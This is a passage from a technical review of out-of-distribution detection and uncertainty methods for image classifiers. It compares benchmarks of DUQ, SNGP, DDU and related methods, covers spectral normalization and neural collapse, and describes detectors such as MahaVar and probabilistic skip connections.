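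## Tests of whether the regularisers work (2021 to 2024)

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods with their own networks and training procedures. Between 2021 and 2024, three groups compared several methods under common conditions. In these comparisons, spectral normalization and the gradient penalty mattered less than their inventors had suggested, although many of the tests used settings too loose to guarantee any protection against collapse.

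### How the methods differ

Postels and colleagues classify deterministic uncertainty methods by how they turn features into an uncertainty score and by how they prevent collapse. The two remedies for collapse in their classification are informative representations and distance awareness, which here means tying distances between features to distances between inputs.

| | Centroids | Gaussian process | Gaussian densities | Flows or invertible networks |
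|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance awareness | DUQ | SNGP, DUE | DDU | none |
| Informative representations | none | none | MIR, contrastive training | PostNet, invertible networks |

The two cells in the bottom row are empty because centroid and Gaussian process outputs use an RBF kernel, which depends on distances between features, and keeping information in the features is not enough to make those distances useful as a score.

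Only the Gaussian density column contains both kinds of remedy, and the gaps make the experiments harder to interpret. If MIR beats DUQ, for example, either the decoder or the Gaussian densities could be responsible.

### Predicting errors on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues reimplemented the methods using the same architecture for each, a residual network with 100 features. The paper's main text describes it as a ResNet-50, but the training details describe it as a ResNet-18. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which contain the original test images with 15 kinds of distortion, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity.

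The main test was whether the uncertainty score separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. The table compares results on this task with ordinary OOD detection by networks trained on CIFAR-10. The published OOD comparison does not include softmax entropy.

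| Method | Errors on CIFAR-10-C | OOD: house numbers | OOD: CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | – | – |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.843 | 0.766 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.638 |

SNGP predicted errors almost as well as the ensemble and was better at identifying CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar. DUQ and DDU predicted errors less well than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network.

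Postels and colleagues chose each setting by validation loss, and the weight selected for DUQ's gradient penalty was zero on CIFAR-10, as it had been on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They therefore tested a centroid classifier with no protection against collapse, so DUQ's result is not evidence for or against the penalty.

DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100. Earlier work attributed a similar failure to the gradient penalty, but Postels and colleagues point to the centroids' moving averages, which can become noisy when there are many classes. A minibatch of 128 images contains about 13 examples per class on CIFAR-10 but one or two on CIFAR-100.

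### Should a feature density predict errors?

DDU's low score on errors is defensible because its feature density was never meant to predict them. DDU uses softmax entropy to identify ambiguous inputs, so a test that scores only the density leaves out half of the method.

A detector can identify foggy pictures perfectly but be much less accurate at identifying classification errors. Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 clear pictures and 75 of 100 foggy pictures correctly, and a detector gives every foggy picture a score of 1 and every clear picture a score of 0. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting fog but only 0.70 for detecting errors, because the classifier labels most foggy pictures correctly and some clear ones incorrectly. If all the test pictures are foggy, the AUROC for errors falls to 0.5.

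Postels and colleagues reply that an uncertainty estimate should reflect how well the model performs. A separate program could detect unfamiliar images without any information about the classifier, so OOD detection alone does not show that a score measures the classifier's own uncertainty. They also suggest that densities predict errors poorly because a density fitted to one network's features describes how the inputs vary, but not how the features would differ if training had produced other weights. An ensemble captures some of the variation across weights.

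Two results support the defense by showing that a method can detect unfamiliar inputs well but predict errors poorly. In the same benchmark, contrastive training with Gaussian densities was the best OOD detector for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.992 on house numbers and 0.921 on CIFAR-100, yet Postels and colleagues list it among the methods that predict errors poorly. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Bálint Mucsányi and colleagues found that a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance was the best at recognizing corrupted ImageNet pictures but did not separate correct from incorrect predictions on ordinary ones.

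Mucsányi and colleagues also scored DDU differently, using its density for OOD detection and, for other tasks, whichever uncertainty score worked best. This is fairer to a method that supplies two scores, and it matches how a designer would use DDU.

The defense does not explain DDU's results in the Postels benchmark, however, because DDU was also the weakest OOD detector there. Mukhoti and colleagues had reported 0.979 on house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100, far above the 0.663 and 0.638 in the table. They used a wider, specially modified network, which may explain part of the gap. If so, DDU depends heavily on the network it is used with.

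The Gaussian density column also allows a comparison of remedies with a similar output, and neither DDU nor the methods that keep information did better throughout. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, MIR reached 0.916 on house numbers and 0.840 on CIFAR-100, so both methods that keep information did much better than DDU. The order changed for networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, where DDU reached 0.764, contrastive training 0.755 and MIR 0.663.

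### Driving in low sun

Postels and colleagues tested the methods on a more realistic task, semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as "road" or "building" to every pixel. They generated pictures of four towns with CARLA, a driving simulator. The training pictures showed the towns at midday. For the test pictures, they lowered the sun step by step from directly overhead to five degrees below the horizon, or added rain.

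The first version of the paper (2021) evaluated the results with the relative area under the lift curve. This metric sorts predictions from most to least certain and measures how much more accurate the more certain ones are. It is 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random one.

| Method | Lower sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.259 | 0.708 |
| SNGP | 0.667 | 0.813 |
| MIR | 0.725 | 0.726 |
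| Dropout at test time | 0.912 | 0.861 |

The methods were about equally accurate on midday images, so the differences come mainly from their uncertainty scores. When the sun was low, SNGP and MIR did much better than softmax entropy. Dropout did better still, but it needs several passes through the network per image. When the sun was below the horizon, all the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network did so with the most confidence.

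The published version also tested DDU, which became significantly worse at predicting errors when the lighting and weather changed. DUQ did not converge on segmentation. Postels and colleagues conclude that the methods can handle large images, since they still classified pixels well, but their uncertainty scores predict errors poorly when conditions change.

### Does a stronger constraint help?

If collapse limits OOD detection and a regulariser prevents collapse, strengthening the regulariser should improve detection, at least until classification suffers. Postels and colleagues tested this by varying the strength of each regulariser in networks trained on MNIST. They measured error prediction on rotated digits and OOD detection on FashionMNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

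MIR tended to perform better with a larger weight on its reconstruction loss, but DUQ, SNGP and DDU showed no reliable relation between regularisation strength and performance.

A larger setting means a stronger penalty in DUQ and MIR but a looser limit in SNGP and DDU. In the published table of correlations, SNGP and DDU have opposite signs, and the paper does not state whether the values were reversed so that larger always means stronger. Either way, tightening the limit went with better results for one method and worse results for the other.

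Postels and colleagues suspect that the reliance on pixel distance is the cause. Their setup suggests two other possible causes. None of the limits they tried was tight enough for the residual-block guarantee to hold. Their MNIST network also had three ordinary hidden layers of 100 units, apparently without residual connections, so spectral normalization could not guarantee protection against collapse there. The test therefore shows that the usual settings have little effect, but not what a strict lower bound would do.

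MIR's advantage also did not extend to harder images. In the supplement to the 2021 version, which covers CIFAR-10 and house numbers, OOD detection and error prediction were both worse when the reconstruction loss was stronger. Postels and colleagues suggest that storing more information about the input makes the density prone to the problem described earlier, in which generative models rank these two datasets in the wrong order.

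The remedies also differ in training time. In the published timings on CIFAR-10, a softmax network took 1.14 milliseconds per image, MIR 1.34, DDU 2.26 and DUQ 3.68. Spectral normalization therefore roughly doubled the training time, whereas van Amersfoort and colleagues had measured an increase of about 4% for DUE. The two groups used different software, which may account for much of the difference.

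### Separating residual connections from spectral normalization

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* comes closer than any experiment described so far to testing the effect of adding residual connections alone. Bertrand Charpentier, who had led the work on PostNet, and two colleagues compared networks without residual connections, with them, and with both residual connections and spectral normalization. They tested each network with DUE's Gaussian process as its output and with NatPN, a successor to PostNet that fits a single normalizing flow to the features of all classes.

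The first test used two round clouds of points that differed only in their horizontal position, so the vertical position carried no information about the class. Networks without residual connections squashed the plane onto a line, as van Amersfoort and colleagues had found in a similar test. Residual connections alone largely prevented this, and adding spectral normalization with a loose limit changed the result little.

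This supports Mukhoti and colleagues' view that residual connections matter more than spectral normalization. Residual connections alone do not guarantee a lower bound, but they seem to make collapse less likely because each block starts out nearly copying its input, and training puts little pressure on it to stop.

The benefit was smaller on images. Combining residual connections with spectral normalization improved OOD detection in some tests of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference for CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals. The gains also varied between OOD sets. The limits chosen on validation data were 4 for DUE and 5 for NatPN, again too loose to guarantee the lower bound.

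The study was less favorable to reconstruction than Postels and colleagues had been. Features collapsed in the toy examples mentioned earlier, and the decoder's copies of CIFAR images lacked fine detail. Training left a larger reconstruction error on these images, so the loss could not ensure that the features kept that detail.

### Pre-training and the fit of the density

Other choices had larger effects than spectral normalization. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD sets for networks that classify CIFAR-100. The OOD score is the density for NatPN and the entropy of the prediction for DUE.

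| Change | NatPN | DUE |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 | 0.769 to 0.891 | 0.817 to 0.902 |
| ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 | 0.818 to 0.891 | 0.880 to 0.902 |
| A more flexible normalizing flow | 0.510 to 0.729 | – |
| Training the feature extractor with the output, instead of freezing it | 0.535 to 0.639 | little change |

Pre-training on ImageNet also raised accuracy, from 76.3% to 84.2% for NatPN and from 76.4% to 82.4% for DUE. Learning to distinguish many kinds of object gives a network features that are useful for both classification and OOD detection. However, pre-training also makes the test easier, because the network has already been trained on a wider range of images. One of the OOD sets, STL-10, takes its images from ImageNet.

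Training the output layer jointly with the feature extractor, rather than attaching it to frozen features, improved detection for NatPN and hardly changed it for DUE. If a distance- or density-based output strongly encouraged collapse, joint training should have made detection worse. The results therefore suggest that the effect is weak for these outputs with a pre-trained network. They do not contradict the two-variable example, in which a loss pulled features towards fixed centroids.

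A more flexible flow raised NatPN's AUROC by 0.219, the largest gain in the table. The feature extractor continued to train with each flow, so the features may have changed too. Still, a gain of this size suggests that the simpler flow fitted the features poorly, and that poor OOD detection can result from a poor density estimate as well as from feature collapse.

Changing DUE's kernel made little difference, with average AUROC staying between 0.757 and 0.762. Using more features generally improved accuracy, but too many made NatPN's training numerically unstable and could reduce its OOD detection.

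The averages combine very different results on the individual OOD sets. Almost every method perfectly detected the set of house-number images with all pixel values multiplied by 255. At the other extreme, NatPN with a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-100 reached only 0.289 on CelebA, a set of face photographs.

### ImageNet

Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 methods on 13 tasks. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it for another 50 epochs with each method. DUQ ran into memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so they could test it only on CIFAR-10. DUQ's class matrices are a likely cause of the memory problem. With 2,048 features, centroids of 512 values and 1,000 classes, the matrices would contain about a billion weights, roughly 40 times as many as the rest of the network.

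One test of OOD detection mixed ordinary ImageNet pictures with copies corrupted at the second of five severity levels. DDU did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis detector did best, but it was the only one trained on examples of these corruptions. Ensembles overtook it at the third level, and it fell below an ordinary softmax network at the fourth and fifth.

DDU's weak result again shows that spectral normalization and a feature density do not ensure good detection. It is less clear that collapse was responsible, because the network first learned its features without spectral normalization and then trained with it for only 50 more passes. The corrupted pictures also still showed familiar objects, whereas DDU's designers mainly wanted to detect unfamiliar ones, and a useful feature extractor should ignore some noise or blur.

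Most methods' AUROC for predicting errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures was within 0.014 of the softmax network's. PostNet and a related method did considerably better but classified fewer pictures correctly, and their advantage disappeared when only models with similar accuracy were compared.

The benchmark also supports DDU's use of separate scores for unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs. Methods such as ensembles and SNGP can split the uncertainty of one prediction into a part for unfamiliarity and a part for ambiguity. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked images similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that allow the split. The Mahalanobis distance and a softmax network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so they provide more distinct information.

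Results on small images did not predict results on ImageNet well. The methods' rankings on the two datasets had a rank correlation of 0.37 for OOD detection and 0.52 for error prediction. This is a serious limitation because most of the evidence for DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU comes from CIFAR-10.

### Collapse and excess sensitivity

A low score on these benchmarks can come from collapse or from the opposite failure, excess sensitivity. With excess sensitivity, an irrelevant change to the input moves the features a long way, and the detector rejects inputs that the network classifies correctly.

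Methods that prevent feature collapse can make networks less accurate when the inputs change. Charpentier and two colleagues trained networks on MNIST's white-on-black digits and tested them on copies colored by removing one color channel. Networks with residual connections and spectral normalization classified these copies less accurately than the others did. The researchers suggest that preserving color in the features can interfere with recognizing the digit.

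The same colored digits also served as one of the out-of-distribution sets, so the network had to classify them correctly in one test and flag them as unfamiliar in another. A network that ignores color does well in the first test but fails the second. Whether ignoring color counts as collapse or as useful invariance depends on what the designer wants.

The AUROC of 0.289 on faces suggests that the problem was the density, rather than collapse or excess sensitivity. The features distinguished many of the OOD pictures from the training pictures, but the density was usually higher for the OOD pictures, as with the first-layer density described earlier. An AUROC near 0.5 is ambiguous, because it can result from collapsed features or from a density that fits them badly. Li and colleagues' approach of training a classifier directly on the features could help separate these cases, but none of the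 three benchmarks used it.

Corrupted images give only indirect evidence about the two failures. On ImageNet, error prediction stayed almost constant for nearly all methods as the corruptions became more severe, even when accuracy fell below 25%. On CIFAR-10, error prediction declined with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's wider range of images may explain the difference. The remedies for collapse cannot be the main cause of this pattern, since the softmax network, which lacks them, showed it too.

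Deliberate changes to an input can test for each failure more directly. Researchers can test for collapse by searching for a large change in content that barely alters the features, as Smith and colleagues did. They can test for excess sensitivity by searching for a change too small to notice that moves the features far from every class. The three benchmarks use distortions, such as fog and blur, that do not depend on the network under test. A change chosen to exploit a particular network can be much smaller and do more damage, so a detector that does well on foggy pictures may still fail on deliberately changed ones.

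## Neural collapse and the choice of layer (2020 to 2026)

The benchmarks of 2021 to 2024 compared uncertainty scores but did not establish what had happened to the underlying features, which research on neural collapse measures directly. That research began with ordinary softmax classifiers and has led to two opposing views of OOD detection. One is that tight class clusters make unfamiliar inputs easier to recognize, and the other is that they are a sign that training has discarded information a detector needs. The same measurements also suggest taking the features from an earlier layer, a remedy that requires no change to training.

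### The four properties

Training usually continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late period in three types of network on seven image datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet. In every combination, the features moved towards the same pattern, which has four properties. Here μ_c is the mean of the features of class c, μ_G is the mean of all features, and C is the number of classes.

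1. Within-class concentration: the features of each class gather at μ_c, so the within-class covariance Σ_W shrinks towards zero.

2. Evenly spread means: the vectors μ_c − μ_G all have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(C − 1). This is the widest angle that C vectors can all keep from one another. It is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

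3. Alignment with the output layer: the softmax layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as μ_c − μ_G.

4. Nearest-mean classification: the softmax layer chooses the class whose mean is closest to the features.

The fourth property follows from the second and third. Expanding the squared distance, as for prototypical networks, shows that when the class means have equal lengths, the mean closest to the features also has the largest inner product with them (all measured from μ_G). The softmax layer selects the class with that mean. Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the output layer is the best least-squares classifier for the features.

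A softmax network thus makes the same decisions as a distance-based output layer with a centroid at each class mean. The features of a class concentrate even without a loss that pulls them towards a centroid, because the softmax loss treats all examples of a class alike. If the network can place each example anywhere in feature space, the best place is the same for all of them. The two layers still give different uncertainty scores, because softmax probabilities do not depend on how far the features are from all the means.

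Papyan and colleagues regard the pattern as beneficial. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch in 18 of their 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) is more skeptical, reporting several settings in which more concentrated training features went with worse results on test data or new tasks. It also shows that the concentration does not carry over to test images for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

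If the training features of a class lie much closer to the class mean than the features of new images of that class do, a distance-based detector whose threshold was set on the training features will reject many ordinary inputs. Setting the threshold on held-out images avoids this.

### Measuring concentration

The size of Σ_W alone is not informative, because doubling all the features quadruples it without changing the pattern. A common solution is to compare it with the total covariance Σ_T, which is the sum of Σ_W and the covariance Σ_B of the class means. The variance ratio is

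Tr(Σ_W) / Tr(Σ_T)

where the trace Tr adds up the variance in all directions. The ratio is 0 if every example sits at its class mean. It is close to 1 if the class means account for almost none of the variation. Jimenez and Katzfuss count a layer as collapsed if its ratio is below 0.2. For two equally common classes with means at −1 and +1 on a single feature, the ratio is exactly 0.2 if each class has a standard deviation of 0.5.

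Papyan and colleagues used a different measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where Σ_B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ_B. It divides within-class variance by between-class variance, but only in directions in which the class means differ.

The earlier two-variable example, in which x2 is irrelevant to the label, shows how much this matters. The values in the table are from neither paper and don't account for the few flipped labels.

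| Features | Variance ratio | Papyan's measure | Distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0 |
| (sign(x1), x2) | 0.50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| (sign(x1), 0.1 · x2) | 0.01 | 0 | 100 |

Papyan's measure is zero for the third extractor even though that extractor keeps x2 in full, because x2 varies only in a direction that does not separate the classes. The variance ratio counts x2, but it can be wrong in both directions. The extractor x1 has a ratio well above the cutoff of 0.2 but has lost x2 completely. The last extractor has a ratio far below the cutoff, yet it places the abnormal input 100 units from the ordinary one, while almost all training examples lie within 0.3 of their class mean. So neither measure alone is enough to determine whether unfamiliar inputs land among the training features.

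### Detectors that exploit the pattern

Several detectors take a trained network as it is and check whether an input's features fit the neural collapse pattern. NCI, from Litian Liu and Yao Qin's *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, relies on the third property. It subtracts the global mean from the features and measures how closely the result aligns with the predicted class's weight vector. It can also use the length of the features.

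Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes instead of only the nearest. They noticed that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, while the distances of an OOD image differ less from class to class. Their score adds the variance of the distances to the usual Mahalanobis score:

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x) + α · Var_c[d_c(x)]

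Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, computed after dividing the features by their length. The constant α sets the weight of the variance, and a low S marks an input as OOD.

Neural collapse explains why the variance is high for familiar images. Suppose every pair of class means is a distance K apart and an input's features equal one of them. The squared Euclidean distance is then 0 to that class mean and K² to each of the other C − 1. The variance of these distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C², or 0.09K⁴ for ten classes. Features at the global mean are equally far from every class mean, so the variance is zero. Kim and Yoon prove that the variance stays close to (C − 1)K⁴/C² when the features of familiar images deviate slightly from their class means.

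Their proof about OOD inputs needs the stronger assumption that OOD features point well away from every class mean. With ten classes and perfect concentration on unit-length means, the cosine of the angle to each mean must lie between −1/3 and 1/3. An OOD input whose features have collapsed onto a class mean has a cosine of 1, so the proof does not cover the failure that makes distance-based detectors unreliable. A further result drops this condition but assumes that familiar features vary only within the subspace spanned by the class means. Even then, an OOD input whose features also lie in that subspace gets the same variance as a familiar one.

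The assumption holds at least on average. Kim and Yoon measured the share of the squared feature length that lies within the class subspace. It was larger for familiar images than for OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and dataset that had at least as many features as classes. *NECO*, a 2024 paper on another detector of this type, reports that OOD features become closer to perpendicular to the class means as training continues.

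Right angles are less plausible for OOD inputs that resemble the known classes. In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that such inputs may fall between the directions of two classes, as an unfamiliar vehicle might fall between cars and trucks. With ten classes, the point halfway between two class means is only 48 degrees from each, so it does not meet Kim and Yoon's condition, but it is only two thirds as far from the global mean as the class means are. *BootOOD* mixes the features of images from different classes and trains an additional output to recognize the mixtures by this shorter distance. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, this outperformed detectors that leave training unchanged.

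The table gives AUROC from Kim and Yoon's experiments, averaged over several OOD sets. The ImageNet column also averages over three networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.899 | 0.787 | 0.808 |
| Nearest training features | 0.918 | 0.784 | 0.834 |
| NCI | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.839 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.881 | 0.669 | 0.802 |
| Mahalanobis, features divided by length | 0.908 | 0.828 | 0.878 |
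| MahaVar | 0.911 | 0.838 | 0.886 |

MahaVar was the best of these scores on the two harder datasets, but most of its advantage over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance comes from dividing the features by their length. On ImageNet, that step added 0.075 and the variance term another 0.009. The variance alone reached only 0.599. The comparison slightly favors MahaVar because Kim and Yoon chose α using OOD validation images, some from the same source as one of the test sets. However, they also tuned the competing methods on the benchmark's validation data.

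A difference among the three ImageNet networks supports the geometric explanation. C class means can be evenly spread only in a space of at least C − 1 dimensions. The variance term raised AUROC by about 0.012 in the two networks with more than 1,000 features, but by only 0.003 in the third, which has 768 features for 1,000 classes.

These results show that familiar features fit the pattern better than OOD features do. They do not establish whether stronger concentration would improve detection, because none of the comparisons varied concentration alone. Shrinking the distances of familiar and OOD features by the same factor would leave the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Detection improves only if the distances of familiar features shrink by a larger factor.

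### Feature length and the findings of Haas and colleagues

L2 normalization, which divides a network's features by their length before the output layer, does change concentration during training. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) studied it in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, but later papers disagree about what they showed. Ray cites their work as showing that normalization brings on neural collapse early and improves OOD detection. *NECO* cites it for the finding that collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better. Yang and colleagues, in their 2026 study of single-domain networks, cite it for the opposite claim, that features close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate and that normalization partly corrects this.

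The title of the 2022 paper links neural collapse with improved detection, as Ray and *NECO* do. But a later paper by the same researchers gives a reason why both readings may be partly true. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023) argue that normalization frees the length of the features from the constraints of neural collapse, and so preserves more information in them. If the output layer receives only the direction of a feature vector h, the loss is the same for h and 2h, so it does not push the feature vectors toward a common length. The length can then carry information about the input that the class label does not determine.

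Normalization may therefore speed up concentration in one respect and relax it in another. Either change could improve OOD detection, so an improvement is weak evidence that concentration helps.

### Evidence that concentration harms detection

The strongest evidence against concentration comes from networks trained on a single kind of image. Yang and colleagues found that training on such data often reduces the features to about as many effective dimensions as there are classes. The variance ratio is consistent with this for five of the eight datasets, where it was at most 0.07, but it was 0.77 for photographs of waste and 0.90 for photographs of rocks. Both datasets have visually varied classes, and Yang and colleagues reason that training cannot remove the variation within such classes without losing information needed for classification.

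The theory predicts problems for the Mahalanobis distance as well, even though this distance gives extra weight to directions in which the training features hardly vary. If the training features have a variance of 10⁻⁶ in some direction, an OOD input that deviates by 0.01 is ten standard deviations away, which adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. However, detectors often add a small constant to each variance to keep the calculation stable. With a constant of 0.001, the same deviation adds only 0.1. The score can therefore lose information that the features still contain in directions where training has removed almost all variation.

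To restore such directions, Yang and colleagues used DINOv2 as a teacher, a network that had learned general-purpose features from varied images without class labels. For each training image, they removed from the teacher's features the directions that separate the class means, and trained the classifier to predict the direction of the remainder as well as the class. After training, they discarded the teacher and the part of the classifier that predicted this direction.

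The table compares the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on different features of ResNet-50 classifiers, averaged over the eight datasets. The OOD inputs are either images of another kind, such as an X-ray shown to a classifier of satellite photographs, or images of the same kind from classes left out of training.

| Features | Other kinds of image | Left-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.912 | 0.724 |
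| Classifier trained with the teacher | 0.956 | 0.776 |
| Classifier with supervised contrastive training | 0.859 | 0.602 |
| Teacher alone | 0.996 | 0.623 |

The teacher improved the classifier on both tests, and the effective number of dimensions rose in 39 of 40 train-and-test splits, from 8.1 to 15.9 for satellite photographs, for example. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, did worse than ordinary training on both tests. When Yang and colleagues trained DINOv2 itself to classify one kind of image, its effective number of dimensions fell and its false alarms generally increased. All these results fit the view that concentration is harmful.

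However, the teacher also supplies knowledge about many kinds of image, which the classifier could not have learned from its own data. Extra dimensions filled with noise would presumably not have helped, so the experiment does not isolate concentration as the cause. The contrastive result also does not hold everywhere. The similar method SSD+ did very well on CIFAR-10, as described earlier. Supervised contrastive training did about as well as ordinary training on left-out classes, at 0.727 against 0.722, when the distance to the nearest training features replaced the Mahalanobis distance.

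The teacher's features keep a great deal of variation unrelated to the classes. They separated other kinds of image almost perfectly but were worse than the ordinary classifier's features at recognizing left-out classes. An unfamiliar type of tissue looks much like the familiar types in most respects, so variation unrelated to the classes can hide the few differences that matter. Some concentration of the features may therefore help with unfamiliar classes, even though it may hurt with unfamiliar kinds of image.

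NCI's results fit this distinction. With the ordinary single-domain classifiers, it scored 0.837 on other kinds of images, compared with 0.912 for the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet, however, it scored higher than the Mahalanobis distance without normalization. NCI mainly compares features with the directions that separate the classes, whereas OOD inputs in single-domain networks usually differ in the remaining directions.

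### The centre-loss experiment

Ray's comparison of a detector trained with and without a centre loss comes closer to varying concentration alone. The loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5, and raised accuracy slightly, from 93.1% to 93.4%. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD set. The CIFAR-100 images come from 50 classes chosen because they don't overlap with CIFAR-10.

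| OOD set | With centre loss | Without |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.9163 | 0.9372 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8955 | 0.9079 |
| Random noise | 0.9980 | 1.0000 |
| Average | 0.9366 | 0.9483 |

The average difference is only 0.0117, and it comes from one training run of each version. Ray repeated the centre-loss version using five random seeds and obtained a mean of 0.9337 and a standard deviation of 0.0085. The single run without centre loss beat all five, but the best of them came close, at 0.9448. The CIFAR-100 result is somewhat more convincing, because the five runs averaged 0.8930 with a standard deviation of 0.0039, and the score of 0.9079 without centre loss is well outside their usual range. Several runs without centre loss would be needed to confirm the effect.

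The small calibration network in Ray's detector learned to separate CIFAR-10 images from noise and from 5,000 SVHN images. Ray tested it on the other 21,032 images in the SVHN test set, so the calibration network had already learned what house numbers look like. This seems to have mattered little. When the calibration network learned to separate CIFAR-10 images from noise alone, the average with centre loss was 0.9377 instead of 0.9366, and the SVHN score was also slightly higher. The version without centre loss did better on CIFAR-100 too, and no CIFAR-100 images were used in calibration.

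Ray suggests that when clusters are very tight, a few directions dominate the estimated covariance, which distorts the Mahalanobis distance. If so, the problem is in the fitted distribution rather than a loss of information in the features. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it does suggest that even a threefold change in concentration has a modest effect for photographs as varied as those in CIFAR-10.

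The evidence does not support a single answer for all networks and OOD inputs. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* therefore treats neural collapse as something to control. Choosing a different layer is one way to get less concentrated features without changing the network.

### Probabilistic skip connections

In a network without skip connections, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. If two inputs have the same features at one layer, they also have the same features at every later layer, but their features may still differ at an earlier one. In 2025, Jimenez and Katzfuss used this fact to build a detector from a trained classifier. They call the addition a probabilistic skip connection because it skips the later layers and attaches a new output that estimates uncertainty. Building it takes four steps.

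1. They pass the training images through the network and compute the variance ratio at every layer. They also measure how accurately the nearest class mean at that layer predicts the labels of validation images.

2. Among the layers with a variance ratio above 0.2, they choose the one with the highest nearest-mean accuracy. If the ratio is very close to 0.2, they combine the layers just before and just after the features collapse.

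3. They project the chosen layer's output to fewer dimensions. This is necessary because an early layer can produce a great many values. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the full covariance matrix would have 131,072 rows and as many columns. They therefore compute a separate covariance for each channel and use a tensor decomposition to reduce the number of channels and the number of positions in the image separately.

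4. They fit a new output to the projected features. It has a Gaussian density for each class to detect OOD inputs, as in DDU, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to predict the label.

Here the variance ratio is a proxy for sensitivity and nearest-mean accuracy for smoothness. Accuracy is necessary because the earliest layers keep the most information but do not arrange it usefully. For example, the first-layer density described earlier ranked house numbers as more typical than CIFAR-10 pictures.

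The projection must not itself cause collapse. In the four networks that Jimenez and Katzfuss checked, the variance ratio stayed the same or rose, for example from 0.28 to 0.50 in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Nearest-mean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. They recommend the smallest projection that leaves both the ratio and the accuracy about the same.

### What spectral normalization does to the layers

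Jimenez and Katzfuss trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalization, using a limit of 3. The variance ratio fell below 0.2 well before the end of the network without normalization, but stayed above 0.2 until the final layer with it. By this measure, the features that a detector would normally use had not collapsed in the normalized network.

Spectral normalization moved the collapse to later layers, but it also made the nearest class mean less accurate at predicting labels in every layer except the last two. Without it, several intermediate layers had a ratio above 0.2 and were about as accurate as the final prediction. Jimenez and Katzfuss conclude that spectral normalization makes the network use more of its depth to separate the classes. An ordinary network separates them earlier and uses its remaining layers to tighten the clusters.

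They observed the same shift in the two-variable example. They trained a small network with residual connections to predict the sign of x1, then changed only x2 in one input. With a tight limit, the last layer kept the changed input separate from the original. With a looser limit, the last layer merged them, but an earlier layer still kept them apart. Unlike the variance ratio, this example directly tests sensitivity to an irrelevant change.

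A limit of 3 is too high for the residual-block bound to apply, so the bound does not explain the delay. The delay also does not guarantee much better detection. In Mukhoti and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, spectral normalization raised the density's AUROC only slightly. If concentration in the last layer had been the main obstacle to detection, delaying it should have helped more, although the two studies used different networks.

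### Does the network need retraining?

Jimenez and Katzfuss tested their method by repeating the DDU paper's experiment with Dirty-MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing. The table gives the AUROC for detecting clothing by feature density and for telling ambiguous digits from ordinary ones by the prediction's entropy.

| Network | Clothing | Ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
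| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18 with skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16 with skip connection | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The unmodified ResNet-18 already detected clothing almost perfectly, so neither remedy could help much. This suggests that spectral normalization did not cause the ResNet's large advantage in the original experiment.

The VGG-16 result is more informative because Mukhoti and colleagues had attributed this network's low score to feature collapse. The skip connection changes none of the trained weights, so the information needed to recognize clothing was still present at an earlier layer and could be used without residual connections or retraining.

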